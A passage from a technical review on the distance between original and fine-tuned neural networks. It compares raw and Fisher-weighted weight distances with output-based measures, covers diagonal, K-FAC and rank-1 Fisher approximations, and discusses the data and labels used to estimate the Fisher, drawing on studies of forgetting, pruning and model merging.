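Kishino and colleagues found a comparable mismatch in published late-pretraining checkpoints of the Pythia language models. The squared distance between the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2 (between 0.15 and 0.33, depending on the model). Ten times as many steps therefore meant about ten times the squared distance but only about 1.6 times the divergence. They attribute this to many different weights computing the same function,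 which corresponds to directions where the Fisher matrix is zero. If so, a weighted distance might also have grown slowly, but they didn't compute one.

### Weights and outputs after fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of distance as signs of forgetting. They used six methods to fine-tune the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, on ten classification tasks. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs for other datasets and recorded how much its accuracy had changed. Their second distance used features, meaning the encoder's internal activations at several depths and its final output, so it is closely related to function-space distance.

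Both distances tracked forgetting. The methods that forgot most moved far from the original encoder in weights and in features, while the two methods with the plain L2-SP penalty stayed closer in both. Mukhoti and colleagues describe the correlation between forgetting and feature distance as strong, but they infer it from plotted curves.

Their next experiment better separates weight distance from feature distance. They replaced the L2-SP penalty with a penalty on feature distance, which left the weights further from the original but the features closer. If weight distance were the better indicator of forgetting, forgetting should have increased, but it decreased for eight of the ten tasks. After fine-tuning on satellite images, for example, accuracy on the other datasets fell by 0.85 points with L2-SP and rose by 1.32 with the feature penalty, while accuracy on the satellite images was 98.2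 per cent with both. This is good evidence against the raw norm, though again not against a weighted one.

Experiments on language models have compared output and feature penalties with EWC, which penalizes a weighted measure of parameter change. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested ways to learn new facts without losing old ones. Penalties on the weights, including EWC, improved accuracy on held-out facts by at most about 5 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Self-distillation, which trains the model to keep its earlier outputs, improved it by about 13. A stronger EWC penalty protected more of the old facts, but only by preventing the model from learning most of the new ones. *From Weights to Features* (2026) compared EWC with a penalty on changes in internal features. EWC and the feature penalty scored almost the same for learning new tasks (0.584 and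 0.580), but the feature penalty scored higher for retention (0.932, compared with 0.896 for EWC).

These experiments test penalties, which is not quite the same as testing measurements. EWC also uses a diagonal Fisher computed at the old weights and then held fixed, while a penalty on outputs stays accurate as the weights move.

Comparing outputs can also reveal changes that test scores miss. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 examples. Accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 per cent, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the original on only 67.2 per cent of the questions, because gains on some questions had offset losses on others. Whether that counts as forgetting depends on whether one wants to preserve the model's behaviour or its accuracy.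 An output distance measures only changes in behaviour, so it can't establish how much damage fine-tuning did. Studies also disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting.

### How well a quadratic form recovers the distance

A weighted distance would still be useful if it closely matched the function-space distance. Quadratic forms like $Q$ replace the network with its straight-line approximation in the weights, which ignores how changes in different layers multiply. Suppose a network multiplies its input by ten weights, all equal to 1, and fine-tuning raises each to 1.1. The output grows by 159 per cent, because $1.1^{10}\approx2.59$, but the straight-line approximation predicts 100 per cent. The true squared distance is then about 2.5 times the predicted one, compared with about 1.1 times if the network had two weights.

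Dhawan and colleagues developed an alternative that keeps these products and makes a straight-line approximation only at each rectifier. To compare it with the quadratic form, they trained networks with different learning rates and training lengths on Split CIFAR100, a sequence of six image-classification tasks. For pairs of these networks, they calculated the true distance over the full training set, then estimated it with each method from the same stored examples. Their quadratic form kept all interactions between parameters, not just the diagonal terms.

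The quadratic form had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.86 with the true distance, and the alternative had 0.96. Their Kendall rank correlations were 0.72 and 0.79, which means the quadratic form ordered about 86 per cent of pairs correctly and the alternative about 90 per cent. In further tests, the alternative's advantage grew with the depth of the network, as expected from the example with ten weights.

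Dhawan and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their claim that the second-order Taylor approximation causes the poor performance of methods like EWC in learning a sequence of tasks. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one, with different approximations of the distance as the penalty. Split MNIST is a sequence of five tasks, each requiring the model to tell two digits apart.

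| Penalty | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC (diagonal Fisher) | 63.1 | 84.0 | 71.6 |
| K-FAC | 80.6 | 95.7 | 72.6 |
| Straight-line approximation, all interactions | 99.5 | 96.5 | 77.6 |
| Dhawan and colleagues' alternative, best version with stored examples | 99.5 | 96.4 | 78.3 |

The straight-line approximation with all its interactions did about as well as the alternative on digits and was less than a point behind on photographs. EWC was 36 points behind the approximation on Split MNIST. The bottom two methods keep stored examples and the top two don't, which may partly explain the differences in scores. Still, simplifying the matrix seems to have lowered performance much more than using the quadratic formula did.

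Dhawan and colleagues found similar results on five small regression datasets, where they estimated how much the loss on a training example would change if that example were removed from the training data. This calculation involves a function-space distance. Rank correlations with the answer from direct optimisation ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 for EWC's diagonal, from 0.86 to 0.98 for an established method based on the straight-line approximation, and from 0.83 to 0.99 for their alternative.

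### The choice of inputs

A function-space distance measures change only on the sampled inputs. If fine-tuning damages a model's French and the reference texts are all in English, the distance may be close to zero. Even suitable data can easily miss rare behaviour. If one input in 10,000 triggers it, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no such input. Kishino and colleagues found that different samples from one text collection gave very similar divergences, but they didn't test texts from other domains.

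*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) penalised KL divergence from the original model on the answers in the fine-tuning data. In Qwen3-8B, a weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a stronger one could slow learning without restoring the earlier abilities. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) applied such a penalty to replayed pretraining data instead, which prevented forgetting better than ordinary next-token training on replayed data. The choice of inputs is a likely reason for the different outcomes, though the experiments also differed in other ways. But data from the new task are sometimes enough. In Mukhoti and colleagues' experiment, a penalty computed only on satellite images also kept the features close to the original model's on ordinary photographs and traffic signs.

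A Fisher-weighted distance also depends on the choice of inputs, because the Fisher matrix is an average over them. For this reason, *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) groups EWC with the methods that depend on auxiliary data, even though EWC's penalty acts on the weights. In the French example, only the raw norm would be certain to show that the model had changed.

### What a stored Fisher matrix adds

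A Fisher estimate remains usable after the data are gone, which was the original purpose of EWC. This matters if the reference data are private or must be deleted. Benjamin and colleagues concede that their own penalty on outputs violates strict online learning because it needs stored examples. The Fisher estimate doesn't need the whole training set either. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) computed a diagonal Fisher estimate for EWC from 100 batches of text that the model had not seen in pretraining.

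Saving space is a weaker argument for comparing outputs. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that for a small digit classifier, EWC stores as many extra numbers as there are pixels in 1,465 digit images, while their penalty used 1,024 images. The difference is far larger for language models. Kishino and colleagues' 10,000 texts take up about 10 megabytes, while a diagonal Fisher for a model with 1.7 billion parameters takes 3.4 gigabytes at two bytes per value.

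The Fisher matrix also helps to locate a change. If $\Delta\theta_l$ is the part of the weight change in layer $l$ and $F_{lk}$ is the block of $F$ that links layers $l$ and $k$, then

$$Q=\sum_l\Delta\theta_l^\top F_{ll}\,\Delta\theta_l+\sum_{l\neq k}\Delta\theta_l^\top F_{lk}\,\Delta\theta_k$$

When the second sum is small, the first sum divides the predicted effect among the layers. A function-space distance is a single number for the whole network. Dividing it among the layers requires putting the fine-tuned weights into the original model one layer at a time and running the model each time, and the separate effects may not add up to the total.

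The two approaches can also be combined. Lu and Ni used a gradient-based prediction to find the badly rounded matrix in Qwen3-32B, then confirmed its effect by comparing outputs.

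## What is lost when only the diagonal is kept

The diagonal approximation keeps one importance value per parameter and sets the rest of the Fisher matrix to zero. A model with two parameters is enough to see what this can do. Let

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.99\\ 0.99 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and compare the steps $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. With the full matrix, the first has $Q=1+1+2\times0.99=3.98$ and the second has $Q=1+1-2\times0.99=0.02$. Without the off-diagonal entries, both have $Q=2$.

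A matrix like this arises when two weights multiply nearly identical inputs. Raising both weights changes the output, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount mostly cancels out. The diagonal shows only that the two weights matter equally on their own, so it distinguishes the two steps no better than the raw norm, which is $\sqrt2$ for both. The alignment ratio $R$ is 1.99 for the first step and 0.01 for the second, but a diagonal estimate gives 1 for both.

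How far off can the diagonal be? If $g$ is the gradient of a sampled output's log-probability, then

$$Q=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i g_i\,\Delta\theta_i\Big)^2\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q_{\text{diag}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i g_i^2\,\Delta\theta_i^2\Big]$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $0\le Q\le d\,Q_{\text{diag}}$ for $d$ parameters. For the step $(1,1)$ in this example, the upper limit is 4, and $Q$ nearly reaches it. For a language model, the limit is billions of times $Q_{\text{diag}}$, so it rules out very little.

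If the signs of the individual weight changes are random, as Lu and Ni found for most rounding errors, the cross terms cancel on average and the diagonal approximation is accurate. There is less reason to expect random signs in fine-tuning.

### Dependence on the choice of coordinates

The same two-parameter model can be written in the coordinates $s=(\theta_1+\theta_2)/\sqrt2$ and $t=(\theta_1-\theta_2)/\sqrt2$. Its Fisher matrix is then $\mathrm{diag}(1.99,\ 0.01)$, which makes the diagonal approximation exact. The model and the steps have not changed, so the earlier error came from the choice of coordinates.

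A diagonal distance keeps the full distance's invariance to rescaling individual parameters, but loses its invariance to mixing them. Multiplying a parameter by a constant divides its Fisher value by the square of that constant, so the rectifier rescaling discussed earlier leaves the distance unchanged. Low-rank adapters allow mixing, because for any rotation $S$ the factors $BS$ and $S^\top A$ have the same product as $B$ and $A$. A diagonal distance computed on the entries of the factors depends on $S$, even though changing $S$ doesn't change the model.

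The diagonal also makes importance look more even than it is. The diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix have the same sum as its eigenvalues, but always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, but both diagonal entries are 1.

In *Rotate your Networks*, Liu, Masana and colleagues (2018) found that the diagonal held 40.8 per cent of the Fisher matrix's energy (normally the sum of squared entries) in one layer of a small digit classifier. They then rotated the layer's inputs and outputs to line up with their main directions of variation, and added two fixed layers so that the network still computed the same function. This raised the diagonal's share to 74.4 per cent.

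Liu and colleagues also used the rotation to improve EWC. They split the ten digits into two tasks and trained on one after the other. EWC in the rotated coordinates clearly beat ordinary EWC at every penalty strength they tried. The function and the type of penalty are the same in both versions, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the coordinates. However, the team trained with Adam, which scales each coordinate's step separately, so the rotation may have changed the training as well as the penalty.

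### Removing one weight at a time

Pruning gave researchers an early reason to care about the off-diagonal entries. Setting weight $q$ to zero is a weight change, and a curvature-weighted distance predicts its cost. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by LeCun, Denker and Solla, dates from around 1990 and uses the diagonal of the Hessian, so the predicted rise in loss is $\tfrac12H_{qq}\theta_q^2$. A few years later, Hassibi and Stork's *Optimal Brain Surgeon* used the full matrix and let the remaining weights adjust. Minimising $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top H\Delta\theta$ subject to $\Delta\theta_q=-\theta_q$ gives a cost of

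$$\frac{\theta_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

Suppose the correlated matrix above is the Hessian for two weights, both equal to 1, and a third weight, also 1, has curvature 0.1 and no interactions with them. Using only the diagonal, we would estimate that removing either of the first two raises the loss by 0.5 and removing the third raises it by 0.05, so we would remove the third. With the full matrix, removing the first weight raises the loss by only 0.01 if the second rises to 1.99 to compensate. The best weight to remove is therefore one of the two that seemed most important under the diagonal estimate. Hassibi and Stork reported that diagonal pruning often removed the wrong weights.

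### K-FAC for a linear layer

K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse published in 2015, keeps an approximation of the interactions within each layer. It relies on the form of a linear layer's gradient. Let the layer compute $h=Wa$, where $a$ is its input, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $h$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the result only by adding $W_{ij}a_j$ to $h_i$, so its gradient is $\delta_ia_j$, and the gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product $\delta a^\top$. The Fisher entry that links $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is therefore

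$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\,a_j\,\delta_k\,a_l]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_i\delta_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_ja_l]$$

The approximation assumes that products of inputs are uncorrelated with products of gradients. Write $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$. The layer's Fisher block is then approximately the Kronecker product of $A$ and $G$, the matrix made of every product of an entry of $A$ with an entry of $G$. Nobody has to write that matrix out to get the distance, because

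$$Q_{\text{layer}}\approx\mathrm{tr}\big(G\,\Delta W A\,\Delta W^\top\big)=\big\|G^{1/2}\,\Delta W A^{1/2}\big\|_F^2$$

This is the squared Frobenius norm of the weight change after reweighting its input and output sides. If both $A$ and $G$ are identity matrices, it's the ordinary squared Frobenius norm.

The table gives the storage for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, at two bytes per entry.

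| Approximation | Entries | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Full block | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 563 terabytes |
| Diagonal | $1.7\times10^{7}$ | 34 megabytes |
| K-FAC | $3.4\times10^{7}$ | 67 megabytes |
| Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC | $5.0\times10^{7}$ | 101 megabytes |

K-FAC needs more storage relative to the diagonal when a matrix is far from square. For a matrix with 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it stores 4.25 times as many numbers as the diagonal. The worst case in a language model is the unembedding layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $G$ alone has $10^{10}$ entries, about 24 times the number of weights in the layer. This matters because Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues lie mostly in this layer.

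The independence assumption can also make K-FAC worse than the diagonal. Suppose a layer has a single weight. On half of the reference inputs, $a^2=4$ and $\delta^2=0$ because the model is certain of its answer. On the other half, $a^2=1$ and $\delta^2=2$. The true Fisher value is $\tfrac12\times4\times0+\tfrac12\times1\times2=1$, and the diagonal gives exactly this value. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $\delta^2$, which gives $2.5\times1=2.5$.

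### Eigenvalue correction, low rank and random projection

The eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC repairs this error. It keeps the eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ and $v_j$ of $A$, but instead of multiplying their eigenvalues it measures the importance of each pair directly:

$$\lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i^\top\delta)^2\,(v_j^\top a)^2\big]$$

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC uses the diagonal of the Fisher matrix in the coordinates defined by K-FAC's eigenvectors. For given eigenvectors, these diagonal values minimize the squared error of the approximation. Liu and colleagues compute the same values when they estimate a diagonal Fisher after rotating a linear layer, so rotated EWC and eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC amount to the same approximation.

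Low-rank methods keep a few eigenvectors of $F$ and count changes in every other direction as zero distance. Each eigenvector takes as much storage as the diagonal, so keeping even a hundred requires a lot of memory for a large model. Those hundred would also miss most of the long tail that Meterez and colleagues measured.

One can also store each example's gradient, compressed from $d$ numbers to $k$ by a random projection, and compress the weight change with the same projection. The inner products of the compressed vectors are correct on average, with errors of typical size $\|g\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|/\sqrt k$. Squaring these inner products adds about $\mathrm{tr}(F)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2/k$ to the estimate of $Q$, so a small $k$ brings back a multiple of the squared raw norm, much as damping does. One can subtract this known term, but the remaining noise can still hide a weak alignment between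 the gradients and the weight change.

### Forgetting with richer Fisher matrices

*Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) gives the clearest evidence that keeping only the diagonal reduces accuracy. It compares the EWC penalty with a diagonal matrix and with a K-FAC matrix, using a small network trained on 50 versions of permuted MNIST in turn. With K-FAC, average accuracy was still above 90 per cent after all 50 tasks, almost as high as for a network trained on all of them at once. Accuracy with the diagonal was substantially lower.

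Testing each penalty at only one strength would leave open whether one version remembered more only because it learned less. Ritter and colleagues show results for strengths of 1, 3 and 100. At each strength, K-FAC was more accurate than the diagonal on the first task, on the latest task and on average. At a strength of 3, the K-FAC network did about equally well on the first and latest tasks. They found no strength that gave the diagonal a comparable balance.

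The two-parameter example suggests why. The diagonal gives the harmful step $(1,1)$ about half its true penalty, so a user has to double the penalty strength to protect the old task. The penalty on the harmless step $(1,-1)$ is then 199 times too large, and the network loses a direction in which it could have learned the new task.

Ritter and colleagues' second sequence consisted of five image collections, and the pattern of accuracies at the end of training fits this explanation.

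| Collection, in training order | Diagonal | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 96.5 | 97.2 |
| notMNIST (letters) | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 81.8 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 53.8 | 59.1 |
| Average | 82.7 | 85.4 |

K-FAC gained 0.7 points on the first collection and 5.3 on the last, so most of the benefit was in learning new tasks while protecting old ones. The table uses one penalty with accumulated importances, close to the version Huszár recommended. With a separate penalty per task, the averages were 83.0 and 85.3. In this experiment, the choice of matrix mattered far more than how the penalties were combined. But K-FAC's advantage was small on the two-task digit split.

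These networks are tiny by current standards. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the same kind of penalty to fine-tuning methods that train only a few parameters. It cites earlier work for the claim that the Kronecker-factored version models the loss more accurately than the diagonal one.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, approximated the Fisher with a single direction instead of its diagonal. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In a model small enough for the full empirical Fisher to fit in memory, the gradients of different examples pointed in nearly the same direction at high noise levels, and the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue was as little as 2.2 per cent of its largest. Keeping only the diagonal gave a relative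 error (in Frobenius norm) close to 1 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the whole matrix with zeros.

Their penalty therefore uses only the mean gradient $\mu$ at the old weights:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\,\big(\mu^\top\Delta\theta\big)^2 \qquad\text{with}\qquad c=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\mu^\top g)^2]}{\|\mu\|^4}$$

It needs no more storage than the diagonal. Wang and colleagues combined both penalties with distillation, which trains the new model to match the old one on generated images. The table shows forgetting, measured by how much an image-quality score (FID) worsens, so lower is better.

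| Images | Distillation alone | With diagonal | With rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.9 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 7.4 |
| ImageNet | 46.2 | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On the first three collections, the diagonal penalty didn't reduce forgetting, while the rank-1 penalty reduced it by more than half. On ImageNet, the difference in forgetting between the two penalties was about as large as its statistical error over three runs, but the final image quality was clearly better with the rank-1 penalty (48.5 against 73.8, where lower is better).

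But without distillation, the rank-1 penalty led to slightly more forgetting than the diagonal one on all four collections. Wang and colleagues explain that such a penalty helps only if the tasks share a good region of weight space, which distillation encourages. The listed settings also include only one penalty weight, 15,000. Ritter and colleagues found that the best strength depends on the approximation, so a separately tuned diagonal penalty might have done better.

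Wang and colleagues found that keeping two to five directions did no better than keeping one. On CIFAR-10, forgetting was between 12.6 and 17.7, compared with 7.4 for the mean gradient. They estimated the extra directions with an iterative method that may not have converged, so the result is weak evidence about whether those directions matter.

The rank-1 pattern probably doesn't carry over to language models. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the squared-error loss of diffusion models. In another image model, whose loss had an additional term, they found that the top eigenvalue made up about 50 per cent of the total, compared with roughly 99 per cent for the diffusion model at high noise. The mean gradient of a fully converged model is zero, so a matrix dominated by the mean gradient partly reflects what the model had not yet learned.

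### Merging with interactions

Off-diagonal entries can matter even more when merging models. Suppose model 1 has weights $(1,1)$ and the correlated Fisher matrix above, so it is sensitive to the sum of its weights. Model 2 has weights $(1,-1)$ and a Fisher matrix with $-0.99$ off the diagonal, so it is sensitive to the difference. The two diagonals are identical, so diagonal Fisher merging returns the plain average, $(1,0)$. Merging with the full matrices returns $(1.99,\ 0)$, which nearly preserves model 1's sum and model 2's difference. The summed weighted distance to the two models falls from 2 to 0.04.

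Keeping the interactions between weights helps only when tasks rely on different combinations of the same weights, because a Fisher matrix shared by all the models still cancels out.

Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023), in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces*, describe several merging methods as choices of this matrix. One of them, RegMean, is designed to preserve each layer's outputs and uses only the input matrix $A$, as K-FAC would if $G$ were the identity. Tam and colleagues add a version with both K-FAC factors. A sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so no formula gives the merged weights efficiently. They compute the weights with the conjugate gradient method instead, which needs only matrix-vector products.

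Tam and colleagues report state-of-the-art results, by a large margin when merging language models trained on different tasks. Their procedure starts from the output of an existing merging method and improves it, and can use different matrices. The results therefore depend on the whole procedure, including the starting point and the solver, so they are weaker evidence about what is lost by keeping only the diagonal than Ritter and colleagues' experiments.

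### Interactions between layers

K-FAC and its eigenvalue-corrected version still drop every interaction between layers. In the earlier example with ten weights, all equal to 1, raising each by 0.1 changes the output by 100 per cent in the linear approximation. For squared error and inputs with an average square of 1, this gives $Q=(10\times0.1)^2=1$. A layer-wise method adds ten separate effects of $0.1^2$ and gets 0.1. If five weights rise by 0.1 and five fall by 0.1, the true $Q$ is zero, but the layer-wise value is still 0.1.

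By the same inequality, $Q$ is at most the number of layers times the layer-wise value. For a model with 250 weight matrices, the layer-wise value therefore underestimates $Q$ by at most a factor of 250, which is large but far smaller than the limit for the diagonal.

Dhawan and colleagues' results suggest that these interactions can matter in practice. On Split MNIST, the straight-line approximation that kept all interactions scored 19 points higher than K-FAC, though the examples it stored may explain part of the gap.

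### The diagonal in current language-model work

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, keep only the diagonal for the usual reason that the full matrix is too large. Their method edits individual facts by changing a few weight matrices and uses a diagonal Fisher penalty to protect everything else. Estimating the diagonal from 1,000 test questions took under 18 minutes on one graphics card. The diagonal also lets them solve for each row of the weight change separately, whereas a K-FAC penalty would link the rows through $G$.

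Even this crude matrix did better than equal weights. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model still preferred the correct answer to the newly inserted one on 75.7 per cent of questions about neighbouring facts, compared with 72.2 per cent when every Fisher value was set to 1. The edits succeeded equally often in both cases. Replacing the largest 1 per cent of Fisher values in each layer with the median removed about half of the advantage.

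K-FAC can be computed even where the full matrix is intractable. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, estimate K-FAC factors for a language model from 32 examples per task. They use the leading eigenvectors to recognise when incoming data belong to a new task and to choose the directions for fine-tuning. To save computation, they compare tasks on only a few layers. Their experiments show that K-FAC is practical to compute in this setting, but not that it measures weight changes better than a diagonal would.

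CrispEdit is an editing method based on K-FAC. Yang and colleagues object that it confines edits to directions of low curvature and so may remove directions that an edit needs, but they don't include it among their twelve baselines. A direct comparison with FisherEdit wouldn't isolate the effect of the curvature approximation, because CrispEdit also uses a hard cut-off where FisherEdit uses a gradual penalty.

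A cleaner test would hold everything fixed except the matrix. Take a set of fine-tunes of one language model, on varied tasks, and one set of reference texts. The exact $Q$ is affordable for each fine-tune. If $\dot z_y$ is the derivative of the model's score for token $y$ along the weight change, then

$$Q=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}(\dot z_y)\big]$$

The exact layer-wise value is found by repeating the calculation with one layer's weight change at a time and adding up the results. The difference between this value and the result for the full weight change is the error from ignoring interactions between layers. The difference between the layer-wise value and the diagonal, computed on the same texts with labels sampled from the model, is the error from ignoring interactions within layers. K-FAC and its corrected version would also belong in this comparison, and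 their rankings of the fine-tunes would matter more than their absolute errors. The test should also record forgetting, because a closer approximation to $Q$ need not predict damage better.

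## Which data and which labels the Fisher is computed from

Even a Fisher that keeps every interaction between parameters requires choosing which inputs to average over and which labels to use in the gradients. Published work differs on both choices.

### A direction that matters on only some inputs

Suppose a model answers yes or no to a text and has two weights. The first multiplies a feature that equals 1 in English texts and 0 in French ones, and the second multiplies a feature with the opposite values. Both weights start at zero, so the model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The Fisher value for the active weight is then $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If a fraction $\rho$ of the reference texts are French,

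$$F=\begin{pmatrix}0.25\,(1-\rho) & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\,\rho\end{pmatrix}$$

The step $(0,1)$ has $Q=0$ with only English reference texts and $Q=0.25$ with only French ones. The French value gives a predicted KL divergence of 0.125, close to the true value of 0.120. The step's alignment ratio $R$ is 0 with the English texts and 2 with the French ones.

The mix of texts can also reverse the ranking of two fine-tunes. Suppose the first changes the weights by $(0.2,\ 1)$ and the second by $(0.5,\ 0)$. Their weighted distances are 0.01 and 0.0625 on English texts, but 0.13 and 0.031 if half the texts are French. The ranking reverses when the French share passes about 17 per cent.

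Few developers publish a language model's pretraining data, so researchers usually compute the Fisher on other texts, often only a few hundred. Such a sample can have a different mix of text from the pretraining data and omit some content entirely. A few hundred short texts contain only a small part of a 100,000-token vocabulary. If a token never occurs in them, its row in the input embedding table has zero gradient (unless the output layer shares the table), so changes to that row add nothing to the weighted distance.

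*MIXSD* estimated importance from 979 examples drawn at random from the same five mathematics, coding and general-knowledge benchmarks on which it measured forgetting. This is sensible for predicting damage on those benchmarks, but it does not show how well $R$ would have tracked forgetting with ordinary web text as the reference data, or whether it would have tracked damage to an ability that none of the benchmarks test, such as translation.

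### Four estimates from the same model

The Fisher also depends on which labels are used. Suppose a two-class model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 for some input. The Fisher value for the model's logit is computed from the gradient of the log-probability, which is 0.2 for "yes" and −0.8 for "no".

- The exact expectation over labels is $0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16$. It takes one gradient per possible label.
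- One label sampled from the model gives 0.04 with probability 0.8 and 0.64 with probability 0.2. This is right on average and takes one gradient.
- The observed label gives 0.04 if it is "yes" and 0.64 if it is "no". Over many such inputs, the average is right only if 80 per cent of the labels are "yes". If all of them are, the estimate is 0.04, a quarter of the true value.
- Squaring a batch gradient means averaging the gradients of several examples before taking the square. For ten such inputs with eight "yes" labels, the average gradient is $(8\times0.2-2\times0.8)/10=0$, so the estimate is zero. Averaging the ten squares would give 0.16.

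More generally, let a parameter's gradient have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across examples. Then for a batch of $b$ independently drawn examples,

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2]=\mu^2+\sigma^2 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\bar g^{\,2}\big]=\mu^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{b}$$

If $\mu$ is zero for every parameter, the batch version is too small by the same factor $b$ for all of them, so the ranking of parameters stays the same. If $\mu$ varies, the ranking may change. With batches of 128, a parameter with $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ gets 0.0078 instead of 1, while one with $\mu=\sigma=0.1$ gets 0.0101 instead of 0.02. The first parameter is then ranked below the second, although it should be 50 times as important.

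This problem disappears if the labels are sampled from the model, because each example's gradient then averages to zero over those labels. Multiplying the squared batch-average gradient by $b$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher, which isn't guaranteed with observed labels.

With language models, the same issue arises within a single text. *MIXSD* processed one example at a time, but it summed the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens before taking the gradient and squaring it. If 100 tokens each have a gradient of 0.1 for some parameter, squaring the summed gradients gives 100, while summing the squared gradients gives 1. The two methods agree on average when answers are sampled from the model, because the products of different tokens' gradients average to zero, but they need not agree for observed answers. Summing over tokens also tends to give examples with longer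 answers more influence.

### How observed labels mislead

For squared error, Kunstner and colleagues write out what using observed labels does. If $f_n$ is the model's prediction for example $n$ and $r_n$ is its error, then

$$F=\frac1N\sum_n\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^\top \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde F=\frac1N\sum_n r_n^2\,\nabla f_n\nabla f_n^\top$$

The empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared error, so one mislabelled example can dominate the estimate. Wiest pointed out the same imbalance in EWC.

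The empirical Fisher is usually defended on the grounds that a well-trained model's probabilities approach the true ones, so observed labels behave like sampled ones. Kunstner and colleagues argue that this holds only if the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data relative to its capacity. They fitted logistic regression to data that violated its assumptions and found that the empirical Fisher could be badly wrong even at the minimum, with plenty of data. High accuracy is not evidence that the empirical Fisher is close to the Fisher, since those models classified at least 85 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 73 per cent for a model whose assumptions held.

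They also used both matrices to choose optimisation steps. On one regression problem, the two steps sometimes pointed in nearly opposite directions, but the empirical Fisher worked well on one of the classification problems. Optimisation inverts the matrix, which magnifies errors in small eigenvalues. A weighted distance doesn't invert the matrix, so these errors may affect it less.

With all interactions kept, the empirical version of $Q$, $\Delta\theta^\top\tilde F\,\Delta\theta$, is to first order the average squared change in the log-probability of the observed answers. A researcher who scores forgetting by accuracy on those answers might prefer it, though it counts improvements and losses alike. But it doesn't approximate the KL divergence between the two models. Saving computation is no reason to use it either, because, as Kunstner and colleagues point out, one sampled label takes no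 more computation than one observed label.

### The effect on elastic weight consolidation

In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) ran EWC with each kind of estimate on Split MNIST and on CIFAR-10 split the same way. The network received each image's task identity. The table gives the final accuracy for each estimate at its best penalty strength, averaged over 30 runs, with standard errors for CIFAR-10.

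| Estimate | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 99.12 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 |
| One sampled label | 99.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 |
| Observed labels | 99.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 |
| Squared gradients of batches of 128 | 99.11 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 |
| No EWC | 85.41 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 |

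On the photographs, van de Ven describes the exact estimate as substantially better than the approximations. The evidence for this is moderate, because the gap between exact and observed labels is 1.63 points, about 1.6 standard errors if the runs were independent, and even the worst estimate kept almost 90 per cent of EWC's gain over plain training. The result for 500 examples is more useful in practice. Using only that many cut the extra training time from 345 seconds to 41 and lost only 0.34 points, so van de Ven recommends using fewer examples rather than cruder labels.

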